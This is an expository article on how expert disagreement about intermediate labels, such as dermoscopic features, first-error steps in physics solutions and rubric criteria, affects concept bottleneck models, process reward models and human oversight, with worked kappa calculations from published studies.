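# Human oversight when expert annotators disagree about intermediate concepts

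## How models are supervised on concepts and reasoning steps

Developers usually train and test an AI system on its final answers, such as a diagnosis, the solution to an equation or a reply to a customer. Some systems also learn from judgments about what comes before the answer. For example, a radiologist marks whether a lung nodule has a spiky border, or a mathematician marks whether step 4 of a solution is valid, and these marks become training data alongside the answer. An intermediate concept is a judgment of this kind, one that a person can understand and that lies between the input and the final answer. Supervising a model on intermediate concepts matters for human oversight because it gives people a way to check how the model reached its conclusion. However, the method depends on labels from qualified experts, who often disagree.

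Experts can disagree about intermediate concepts even when they agree on the answer. Dermatologists recognise basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, partly by patterns visible under magnification, such as ulceration, leaf-shaped areas and branching blood vessels. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues, 2024), four dermatologists independently labelled 204 images. Their kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, was 0.908 for the diagnosis (the abstract gives 0.990). For the seven patterns, it ranged from 0.14 for pigment network, which counts against the diagnosis, to 0.67 for branching vessels. Biopsies cannot confirm whether a pattern is present, but they confirmed the shared diagnosis in 88 of the 91 lesions biopsied.

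One of the four dermatologists accounts for much of the gap. On pigment network, the other three reached pairwise kappas between 0.59 and 0.75, while no pair including the fourth exceeded 0.11. But the other three also agreed poorly on leaf-shaped areas (0.35 to 0.49) and on the rare spoke-wheel pattern (0.20 to 0.43). The choice of labels also changed the software's output. When Silva-Clavería and colleagues trained the same network once on one dermatologist's labels and once on a statistical consensus of all four, the two versions found the same set of patterns in only 55.5% of the test images.

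Judgments like these enter training in four main places, and in each one the standard method has room for a single correct value.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used knee X-rays as one of their two test cases. The input x is the image, the concepts c are ten findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer y is the severity of osteoarthritis on a four-level scale. One function, g, maps the image to predicted concepts, and a second, f, maps the predicted concepts to a grade, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). A common way to train both at once is to minimise

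answer loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ × concept loss(g(x), c)

where λ sets how heavily errors on concepts count against errors on the answer. Koh and colleagues also trained the two functions separately. Every version includes the concept loss, which compares the model's prediction with c, and c holds exactly one value per concept.

The same assumption applies when the model is in use. In an intervention, a person replaces a concept value that the model predicted, and the model recomputes its answer. To simulate this, Koh and colleagues used an "oracle" that supplied the true value of any concept on request, taken from the dataset's own labels. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Two radiologists had read each X-ray for overall severity and joint-space narrowing, with a procedure for settling certain discrepancies, but only one had read each of the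 other concepts. The "true" value for a bone spur is therefore what one radiologist recorded, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

A hard label records a single value as correct, such as 1 for "present", while a soft label records a probability or a distribution over the possible values. If three of four dermatologists see a leaf-shaped area, a majority vote gives the hard label 1 and the vote share gives the soft label 0.75. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) lets concepts take any value between 0 and 1, both in training and in interventions, because earlier work had generally treated the intervening person as always certain and correct. The paper's soft labels express one person's confidence, which is different from a vote share even when the numbers match. A label of 0.5 could come from two confident doctors who contradict each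 other or from one doctor who cannot tell.

### Process reward models

A reward model learns from judgments to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model or to choose among that model's outputs. Outcome supervision uses judgments of the final answer only, while process supervision uses judgments of each step of the written reasoning. A process reward model scores individual steps.

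Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label each step of model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or, if ambiguous, neutral. They trained a reward model to predict these labels. It scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so a solution with one step rated 0.5 and the rest rated 1 scores 0.5. They supervised steps only up to and including the first incorrect one. Many later datasets therefore store a first-error label, which identifies the earliest wrong step or records that there is none.

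Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write out the standard training objective before proposing a way to do without human labels. Each solution comes paired with one "ground truth" position for the first error, and training maximises the probability that the model gives to that position. Let r₁ be the model's probability that step 1 is correct, r₂ the same for step 2, and so on. If the label names step 4, the quantity to maximise is

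log r₁ + log r₂ + log r₃ + log(1 − r₄)

Suppose a second expert thinks the argument already failed at step 2. With that label, the quantity is log r₁ + log(1 − r₂), which leaves out steps 3 and 4. Training on this label pushes r₂ down, whereas training on the first label pushes it up. Gadetsky and colleagues stop at the first error because it can be unclear what counts as a correct step after a mistake.

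### Comparisons and rubrics

Preference reward models learn from comparisons between whole responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. For each pair, the training loss takes one preferred and one rejected response and widens the gap between their scores, which represents the log odds that a person would choose the preferred response. When labellers disagree about a pair, the training data can only mark one response as preferred or include examples that contradict each other. Disagreement was common, as the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

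When labellers compare two responses, they weigh intermediate concepts such as truthfulness, harmlessness and helpfulness, but report only which response they prefer. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward usually attaches to the entire response. Instructions can change how labellers weigh these concepts. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when collecting training data, then asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A careful labeller could therefore rank the same two responses in opposite orders at the two stages without making a mistake.

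Rubric rewards bring the separate judgments back into view. A rubric criterion is one written requirement that a response either meets or does not, for example that it tells a patient with chest pain to seek emergency care. In the explicit version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested, a language model acting as judge gives each criterion a 1 or a 0, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

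reward = (sum of weight × verdict) / (sum of weights)

One rubric scheme gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, a response that meets all three earns a reward of 1, while a response that the judge decides fails only the important one earns 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. The reward must be one of these two values even when two qualified doctors would disagree about whether the response meets that criterion. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds negative weights for undesirable properties, but also requires a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion.

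Gunjal and colleagues obtained their best results from a looser version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10. This avoids hand-set weights but leaves no separate verdict on each criterion for a person to dispute. In both versions, experts can also disagree earlier, about which criteria belong in the rubric and how much each should weigh.

### What intermediate feedback offers an overseer

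Collecting all these labels costs far more than checking answers, but one reason to pay for them is that people can inspect the result. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision shows exactly where an error occurred and rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) adds that outcome supervision may reward a process nobody would approve of, and is harder to scrutinise. Process supervision also improved performance in mathematics. When reward models picked the best of 100 solutions to questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process-supervised model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model. OpenAI cautioned that nobody knew how far this would apply to other fields.

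Users can correct the concepts in a concept bottleneck model as well as inspect them. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can change that one value and get a new grade. The model uses the corrected value because it computes the grade only from the concepts. Written reasoning has no such guarantee, since a chain of steps can read well without reflecting the computation that produced the answer.

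Checking only the final answer lets through solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with the correct answer, 24 (about one in six) contained an error in the reasoning. That count rests on contested judgments, since the lead author's adjudication decided the label for 16 of the 24. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematics that a right-or-wrong reward would accept.

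### Measuring agreement

All of these uses need a label that someone can defend, so the first thing to establish about a concept is how far qualified people agree on it. Raw agreement, written Po, is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters annotators who mostly give the same common answer, since they would often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

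Here Pe is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by multiplying the two annotators' frequencies for each label and summing the products. The numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and ordered or numerical scales, where small disagreements should count less than large ones. Researchers often interpret values above 0.8 as almost perfect agreement, above 0.6 as substantial, above 0.4 as moderate and above 0.2 as fair.

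Those bands can mislead when one label is much more common than the rest. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), pairs of oncologists used patient files to answer questions about people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Level 1 questions needed a single record, such as whether a patient was currently taking a given drug. Level 2 questions required piecing together events over time, and Level 3 questions required applying medical criteria across many documents. One set of patients came from a Munich hospital and the other from MIMIC-IV, a public critical-care database. The last column below shows the chance agreement that each pair of published figures implies, calculated by rearranging the kappa formula.

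| Patients | Level | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa | Implied Pe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 1 | 192 | 83.3% | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Munich | 2 | 168 | 74.6% | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Munich | 3 | 83 | 61.4% | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| MIMIC-IV | 1 | 40 | 75.0% | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| MIMIC-IV | 2 | 32 | 81.2% | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| MIMIC-IV | 3 | 14 | 78.6% | 0.73 | 0.21 |

On the simplest questions (Level 1), raw agreement differs by about 8 points between the two sets of patients, yet kappa falls by half. More than half of that drop comes from the mix of answers. In MIMIC-IV, 72.5% of the Level 1 answers were "False", so two oncologists would often have matched by chance. Had chance agreement been 0.46, as in Munich, the same 75.0% raw agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.54 instead of 0.34. The 0.34 is also imprecise, because with 40 items its standard error is about 0.18 by the usual approximation.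 In the Munich rows, by contrast, raw agreement falls by 22 points from Level 1 to Level 3 but kappa falls by only 0.12, probably because the harder questions allow many more possible answers, which makes chance matches rarer.

A low kappa on a rare concept can reflect real disagreement as well as the concept's rarity. Silva-Clavería and colleagues suggest rarity as one explanation for the low kappa on the spoke-wheel pattern, which their first dermatologist marked in 12 of 204 images. Suppose a second dermatologist also marks 12, and the two have 3 images in common. Raw agreement is then 91%, chance agreement is 89%, and kappa is 0.20, which matches the published value for the first two dermatologists. But they agree on only 3 of the 21 images that either of them marked. A model has to learn to detect the pattern from those 21 images, and for that purpose 0.20 is a better guide than 91%.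 Kappa is most useful when reported with the raw agreement and the frequency of each label.

Agreement coefficients don't distinguish mistakes from real differences of opinion. In the Munich records, the two oncologists agreed outright on 65.2% of the 500 questions, and a senior haematologist settled another 28.6%. Of the settled cases, 39.2% were equivalent answers in different words, and 36.4% involved an error or omission that would not have changed a clinical decision. In 8.4%, the oncologists had reached conclusions that would lead to different treatment, and in 7.0%, the question or the record was ambiguous. One person classified all the settled cases and had also drafted the questions, so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

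## How often experts disagree about concepts and steps

The Munich oncologists could look up the answer in a patient's file, and most of their disputes were about wording or minor omissions. For many intermediate concepts, experts have less to look up. A new solution to a physics problem, for example, has no answer key for its fourth step. Published agreement on such judgments ranges from almost perfect to barely above chance, partly because researchers collected the labels in different ways. Two experts who correct the same machine-written draft, or who can see each other's marks, tend to agree more than two who start from a blank form.

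### Visual features

Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, measured agreement on features that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. Five blinded observers from dermatology departments in Madrid assessed the same 200 magnified images, about half of them melanomas. One observer had more than ten years' experience with dermoscopy, two had more than five and two had less than five. The table groups the results by Fleiss' kappa.

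| Range | Features and their kappas |
|---|---|
| Above 0.50 | Shiny white streaks 0.55 |
| 0.45 to 0.49 | Asymmetric structure (yes/no) 0.49; varied vessel shapes 0.48; regression 0.47; three or more colours 0.46; asymmetric colour (yes/no) 0.46; streaks 0.45 |
| 0.40 to 0.42 | Atypical pigment network 0.42; pseudolacunae 0.41; negative pigment network 0.40 |
| 0.30 to 0.38 | Irregular globules 0.38; irregular vessels 0.37; irregular blotches 0.37; asymmetric structure (0, 1 or 2 axes) 0.36; asymmetric colour (0, 1 or 2 axes) 0.35; blue-white veil 0.35; rainbow pattern 0.34; milky red areas 0.30 |
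| Below 0.25 | Prominent skin markings 0.23; blue-black pigmentation 0.18; hypopigmented areas 0.16; structureless brown areas 0.05 |

No feature reached 0.6, the usual threshold for "substantial" agreement. Prominent skin markings and blue-black pigmentation are recent additions to dermatologists' vocabulary. Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues consider both well defined, so clear definitions alone did not produce agreement. They recommend that simple diagnostic schemes for non-experts include only features that most dermatologists identify easily. The letter doesn't report raw agreement or how often each feature occurred, so rarity may explain some of the lowest values.

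Observers also agreed less when a question asked for more detail. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.49 on whether a lesion's structure was asymmetric, but 0.36 on whether it was asymmetric along zero, one or two axes. A finer scale records more detail but gives observers more ways to differ, and Fleiss' kappa treats "one axis" against "two axes" as a complete disagreement. Similarly, in *Visual discrimination of screen-detected persistent from transient subsolid nodules*, a study of lung scans, pairs of readers agreed 64% of the time on a nodule's margin but 47% of the time on the subtype of a well-defined margin.

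The best-known source of lung concept labels is LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans with ratings by four radiologists. According to *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (2021), each radiologist first worked alone, marking nodules and scoring nine attributes of the larger ones, including lobulation (a lobed outline), spiculation (a spiky border) and likely malignancy. In a second round, each radiologist reviewed the annotations with the others' anonymised marks in view. The released ratings are therefore not fully independent, and may agree more than they would have if the four had only worked alone.

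The collection also has inconsistent spiculation and lobulation scores in 100 of the first 399 cases released, according to *Lung Nodule Classification Using Biomarkers, Volumetric Radiomics and 3D CNNs* (Mehta, Jain and colleagues, 2020). Removing the affected data cut the study's sample from 6,859 nodules to 4,505. Mehta and colleagues also found that a model using only the radiologists' attribute scores predicted malignancy better than one that used the scans as well. But the malignancy scores came from the same radiologists, and the researchers could not rule out cognitive bias. A radiologist who already suspected cancer may have been more likely to record a spiky border.

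Kalsi, Linton-Reid and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on several of the same attributes directly in *Semantic CT features and differentiation model*, by having nine thoracic radiologists read the same 30 scans of lung lesions. Kappa was 0.89 for cavitation (a hollow space in the lesion), 0.58 for central or peripheral position and 0.51 for spiculation. It was 0.42 for a smooth or irregular contour, 0.39 for density, 0.38 for emphysema, 0.27 for lobulation and 0.22 for whether a blood vessel feeds the lesion.

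Disagreement on one of these features can change the answer. Kalsi and colleagues later used the features in 649 scans to distinguish a new lung cancer from the spread of an earlier cancer. Emphysema, a form of lung damage linked to smoking, had the most weight, and recording it multiplied the odds of spread by 0.20. Suppose the model gives a 50% probability of spread when one radiologist records no emphysema. If a second radiologist records emphysema and agrees on everything else, the probability falls to 17%.

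Other radiologists have agreed far better on the same features. In *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator*, a study of solid nodules less than a centimetre across, kappa was at least 0.80 for spiculation and 0.77 for lobulation. Developers therefore can't rely on a single agreement rate for spiculation, because it depends on the readers, their instructions and the mix of cases. In the same study, three radiologists judged twice whether each nodule had uniform density. They changed their own answers in 60, 45 and 32 cases, and disagreed with one another in 179. Experts would therefore disagree in some cases even if they all applied the same standard.

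### First errors in physics solutions

Before labelling their 237 physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot to find out which judgments annotators could make reliably. The lead author worked through nine solutions as examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently labelled 18 others. On average, two annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They named the same first wrong step only 43.4% of the time.

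Counting neighbouring steps as a match raises the last figure to 64.3%, so more than a third of the mismatches were off by a single step. Yeadon and colleagues observe that either of two adjacent steps could often be defended as the first error. A one-step difference may matter little to a physicist, but it reverses a process reward model's training signal on the earlier of the two steps.

The annotators' discussions were most often about exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach, finds that it doesn't work and moves on. Yeadon and colleagues decided that an abandoned attempt is not an error unless the model asserts something false while making it. This part of the disagreement arose because the annotators did not yet have a rule to follow, so a written one could plausibly reduce it.

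The pilot also included two other judgments, which the main study dropped. In one, annotators rated how coherent the solution was, and 92.2% of the 103 responses gave the same value. Annotators would have agreed often on coherence, but a model would have learned almost nothing from their ratings. In the other, annotators identified the type of error, and 74.5% of the responses fell into two of the available categories.

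In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged its labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after further rounds of debate. For the solutions that both had covered, the physicists' labels matched the debate's on whether the answer was correct in 95.6% of cases, and on whether the solution contained an error in 79.3%. Where both named a wrong step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected from choosing steps at random. These figures compare people with AI models, so they don't measure disagreement among experts, but as in the pilot, agreement was highest on the answer and lowest on which step was wrong. The lead author had to settle the label for 42 of the 237 solutions.

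### Steps in clinical reasoning

Step labels in medicine look more reliable at first. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models insert errors, such as an invented test result or a missing safety check, into sound chains of medical reasoning. Their system then proposed which steps were wrong, and physicians accepted or corrected the proposal. Two physicians reviewed each of 1,000 cases without seeing each other's responses. Their labels matched on 84.71% of the 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.691.

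However, both physicians started from the same proposed labels, and accepting the proposal counted as a physician's own judgment on every step. If each physician changed 8% of the labels, and their choices of which to change were unrelated, they would still match on about 85% of steps because both would leave most labels alone. The published figure is therefore compatible with broad agreement about medicine, but also with very little agreement about which labels needed correcting. Knowing how often both physicians changed the same label would help to separate these possibilities. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the errors that models make on their own, which Yeadon's annotators had to find.

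Physicians who begin without a draft agree less often. In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) divided 194 real emergency cases into stages, each of which added a piece of evidence, such as a laboratory result. Two emergency physicians independently scored how each new piece of evidence changed the likelihood of a particular diagnosis, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). They gave the same score 52.6% of the time. Mehandru and colleagues cite a similar result from Brodeur and colleagues (2026), whose two physicians gave the same score to 54% of lists of possible diagnoses, with a kappa of 0.51.

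The emergency physicians seem to have agreed more on their final rankings of the possible diagnoses than on the individual updates. The rankings had a correlation of 0.766, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This can't be compared directly with the 52.6%, because exact agreement counts +1 against +2 as a disagreement, just like −2 against +2, while a rank correlation gives credit for near misses. Two doctors could agree on the direction of almost every update and still give the same score only half the time.

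Some clinical judgments concern values as well as facts. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 dilemmas written with the help of a language model and physician reviewers. Each offers two medically reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient go home. Eight physicians labelled whether each recommendation promotes, violates or is neutral towards four values: autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. Two or three of them labelled each case without seeing the original labels. Pairs agreed 59.0% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.527.

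In 83% of the disagreements, one physician chose "neutral" and the other did not, so most disputes were about whether a value was at stake at all. In only about 7% of all comparisons did one physician think a recommendation promoted a value while the other thought it violated the same value. A majority vote would record a single answer and hide what the physicians disagreed about.

### Facts that lawyers consider relevant

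Agreement on reasons can be low even between two specialists who helped to refine the instructions. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, recruited two experts in human rights law, one of whom had been a case lawyer at the European Court of Human Rights. After a pilot on ten other cases, the two read the facts of 40 of the Court's cases. For each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant invoked, they highlighted the facts that bore on whether the state had violated it and predicted the outcome. Across the 76 pairs of a case and an article, word-by-word agreement between their highlights had an average kappa of 0.24, with individual pairs ranging from −0.03 to 0.56.

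In a case of average length, the facts run to 2,764 words, of which one lawyer highlighted 485 and the other 373. At those lengths, a kappa of 0.24 means that both lawyers would have highlighted roughly 150 of the same words. They would still agree on about 80% of all the words, mostly because neither highlighted them.

Missing information explains some of the gap. The Court's database tends to omit secondary allegations, and the lawyers' kappa averaged 0.09 on the omitted allegations but 0.28 on the others. Xu and colleagues restored the omitted allegations by hand but did not tell the lawyers which ones were secondary, a distinction the lawyers said strongly affected how they read a case.

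Xu and colleagues also tested whether the lawyers highlighted different facts when they predicted different outcomes. The paper's coding of this variable contradicts its discussion of the result, but the published averages help to resolve the conflict. One group of pairs had an average kappa of 0.225 and the other 0.341. The overall average was 0.24, so the second group must contain only about one pair in eight. Two specialists are unlikely to have predicted the same outcome in so few cases, so the second group is probably the one in which their predictions differed.

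On that reading, the lawyers predicted the same outcome in about seven pairs out of eight, and their highlights overlapped more when their predictions differed. The lawyers explained this by saying that they could select the same facts but interpret them differently. Overlapping highlights are therefore weak evidence that two lawyers reasoned the same way.

Low human agreement also changes how to judge a model. Xu and colleagues identified the words that most influenced several trained models and compared them with each lawyer's highlights. The kappas were about 0.12 for one lawyer and between 0.09 and 0.10 for the other. These are poor, but they are more naturally compared with the kappa of 0.24 between the two lawyers than with perfect agreement, which would be 1.

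### Does agreement fall from the answer to the step?

Several studies measured how much experts agree on an answer and on the reasoning behind it, including Silva-Clavería and colleagues' comparison of four dermatologists. It seems natural to expect more agreement on the answer.

| Material and annotators | Measure | Agreement on the answer | Agreement on concepts or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer images, four dermatologists | Kappa | 0.908 | 0.14 to 0.67 for seven patterns |
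| Physics pilot, six annotators | Raw | 93.0% | 85.9% on whether there is an error, 43.4% on the exact step |
| Physics main study, physicists and a model debate | Raw | 95.6% | 79.3% on whether there is an error, 51.4% on the exact step |
| Lung lesions, nine radiologists | Kappa | 0.44 | 0.22 to 0.89 for eight features |
| Clinical dilemmas, separate panels of 25 and eight physicians | Kappa for answers, alpha for concepts | 0.244 | 0.527 for value labels |

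The skin cancer and physics results fit the expectation. In physics, part of the drop in agreement comes from the number of possible labels, since an answer is either right or wrong, while a typical faulty solution has ten or more steps. Correcting for chance narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Yeadon and colleagues' final labels mark 65% of the answers as correct and 45% of the solutions as containing an error. If the physicists and the models used the labels with those frequencies, kappa in the main study was about 0.90 for the answer and 0.58 for the presence of an error. The same correction gives 0.43 for the exact step, using the published chance rate of 15.1%.

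In the lung results, radiologists did not generally agree less about features than about the type of lesion. Their kappa for lesion type was 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.48). Agreement was clearly higher for cavitation and position and clearly lower for lobulation and the feeding vessel, while the intervals for the other four features overlapped with the interval for lesion type. A radiologist asked to explain a diagnosis might therefore cite features that colleagues would dispute less than the diagnosis itself.

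The clinical dilemmas reverse the order, with physicians agreeing less about which recommendation to choose than about the value labels, at least on the chance-corrected measures. Chandak and colleagues asked 25 physicians to choose between the two recommendations in each case, without seeing anyone else's answers, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.244. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation. But raw agreement was slightly higher for these choices than for the value labels. With two options, chance agreement is at least 50%, so a kappa of 0.244 implies that pairs of physicians made the same choice at least 62% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the value labels, which had three options. The alpha for those labels also gives partial credit when one physician chooses "neutral", whereas the kappa for a two-way choice gives none.

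How much the annotators agreed probably depended on how firmly something outside their judgment settled the answer. People labelling a physics solution could compare its final answer with a reference answer, but had to find the first error by reading the argument. The radiologists had no reference answer for a lesion's type while reading the scan, and Chandak and colleagues had chosen dilemmas in which physicians could reasonably make either recommendation. Agreement on the answer is a poor guide to agreement on the concepts behind it, so developers need to measure the two separately.

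### How selection raises published agreement

The highest agreement figure for reasoning steps comes from a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) report that two human annotators agreed on the positions of errors more than 95% of the time. This is far above the physics figures, but the researchers drew the 200 solutions in the check only from those where two AI models had already agreed on the label for every step.

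When the models disagreed on a solution, two people labelled it, and a third stepped in if they differed. Zhao and colleagues discarded the solution if all three gave inconsistent labels. Where the models had disagreed most, the researchers also removed solutions with poor reasoning, badly divided steps or unreliable model labels before human labelling began. The 95% figure supports their decision to trust the models' labels when the two models agree, but it is weak evidence of how often people would agree on a solution chosen at random.

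Suppose 60% of solutions are clear and annotators agree on 95% of them, while the other 40% are contentious and annotators agree on half. Overall agreement is 77%, but a researcher who checks only the clear solutions will report 95%. If the researcher also drops the contentious solutions from the published dataset, the 95% figure will be correct for that dataset. But a model tested on it won't be tested on contentious solutions, which it will have to handle in use.

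Zheng and colleagues used a filter of this kind in MedPRMBench, adopting a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. They excluded 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate cases because the correction failed this vote. Some of those physicians were presumably wrong, but the filter also removes cases in which a physician noticed a mistake that models tend to miss. The 84.71% agreement comes from the physicians' initial responses, before the vote, so the filter did not inflate it.

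Removing items is sometimes justified. Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 of their 90 main-study questions during labelling. Some were self-contradictory or lacked information needed to determine an answer, so no expert could have labelled their solutions reliably. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question about how long a material would last under repeated stress depended on whether the solver assumed a limit of one million or ten million cycles, both standard choices. Experts could have disagreed about that answer without making a mistake, and more information about physics would not have resolved the disagreement.

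## Why experts disagree

Disagreements about intermediate concepts have at least five causes: slips, missing information, unclear definitions, different standards, and questions with no determinate answer. Stating a cycle limit would have fixed the physics question about repeated stress, but no added fact would settle a dispute between two doctors who know the same things about a patient and judge a chatbot's reply by different standards.

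Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) divide the causes similarly in *Data Annotation as Measurement*. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish errors, ambiguous instructions, data with too little information, and subjective judgment, and add a category for using the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI model to answer questions about human preferences.

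### Five causes and how to tell them apart

A slip is a label that the expert would withdraw on a second look. *Interrater Disagreement Resolution* (Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti, 2021) describes specialists who scored paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine for evidence of his views on knowledge. One of them gave different scores to two paragraphs that made the same point in different words, and corrected this after talking to a colleague. Having an expert label the same item again weeks later can expose a slip without a discussion, because the expert is unlikely to repeat it.

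When a question leaves out information, experts fill the gap with their own assumptions. In the stress question that Yeadon and colleagues dropped, a physicist who assumes a limit of ten million cycles would mark a step that uses one million as an error, while another who assumes one million would accept it. If their labels match once the question states the limit, the missing information caused the disagreement.

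When a definition is unclear, experts can have all the facts and still disagree because they read the concept differently. Another team that Oortwijn and colleagues observed checked whether articles on the history of philosophy made "wide-scope" claims, which span several decades, periods or intellectual movements. The annotators discovered afterwards that they had understood the term differently. Kappa was about 0.45 on the two questions about such claims, compared with 0.71 for the whole task. To test for this cause, researchers can rewrite the definition and have the experts label again independently. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), kappa between two experts rose by 0.11 to 0.17 after they discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines.

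Experts can also understand a concept the same way but require different amounts of evidence before applying it, or disagree about what a good response must contain. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their ratings. They agreed least on "boundaries", which covers how clearly a response states the AI's limitations. One psychiatrist's average was 3.8 and another's was 2.1. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said they gave high marks only when the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one accepted any response that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

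In that study, the strict psychiatrist gave a 2 for boundaries to 163 of the 170 responses that the lenient one gave a 4. This pattern is weaker evidence of different standards than the gap between their average scores, because the strict psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of all 360 responses. About 157 such pairs would be expected even if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. Jafari and colleagues also argue that the strict psychiatrist had a coherent outlook, because this psychiatrist gave the highest scores of the three on both harm scales, which they interpret as seeing more danger. However, they describe every scale as running from 1 for worst to 5 for best, which would reverse that interpretation.

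Differences in how often annotators use a label can suggest that they have different thresholds. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while two experienced colleagues marked 30.0% and 24.7%. The new annotator may have had a lower threshold, but may also have missed what the others had learned in earlier rounds.

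The other sign is whether annotators point to the same evidence. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyses non-experts who labelled posts as hateful or merely offensive and highlighted the words behind each decision. When two annotators chose different labels, both had highlighted on average 59% of the words that either had highlighted, compared with 57% when they agreed. This makes misreading an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, though someone can highlight the right words and still choose a label carelessly.

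Finally, some questions have no determinate answer. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked annotators which medical relation a sentence expressed between gadolinium, a contrast agent used in scans, and a disease seen in patients with kidney failure who receive it. Some chose "cause" and others "side effect". The definitions differ clearly, since "cause" requires that the drug be sufficient for the disease and "side effect" only that the drug can lead to it. Yet neither experts nor laypeople could tell which one the sentence expressed. Knowing more about gadolinium doesn't help, because the sentence doesn't specify which relation it means.

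Experts sometimes disagree because the labels overlap. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) breaks categories into separate criteria and flags sentences that meet the criteria for more than one category. On 500 sentences labelled by five experts, the two categories that overlapped most often were also the pair the experts most often disagreed about. If a sentence really belongs to both categories, allowing two labels might help, but a tighter definition will not.

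The table shows what three checks should reveal if only one cause is at work.

| Cause | The same expert labels the item again | Experts receive the missing fact | Experts receive a sharper definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Label usually changes | Little effect | Little effect |
| Missing information | Label follows whatever the expert assumes | Labels converge | Little effect |
| Unclear definition | Label usually stays the same | Little effect | Labels converge, and experts accept the wording |
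| Different standards | Label usually stays the same | Little effect | Labels converge only if some experts apply a rule they reject |
| No determinate answer | Label may change without a reason | Little effect | Labels converge only by convention |

A sharper definition can therefore produce agreement in three of the five rows. To tell whether the experts disagreed because the definition was unclear or because their standards differ, researchers also need to ask them whether the new wording captures what they meant. For example, the strict psychiatrist could learn to give a 4 to responses that never mention AI but would still think them inadequate.

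Researchers rarely ask annotators to rate the same item twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a major archive of language research reported measuring whether annotators agreed with themselves. One of their interviewees said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." They also cite research in which managers treated low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay, even though widespread disagreement more often points to unclear instructions or inadequate data.

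### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

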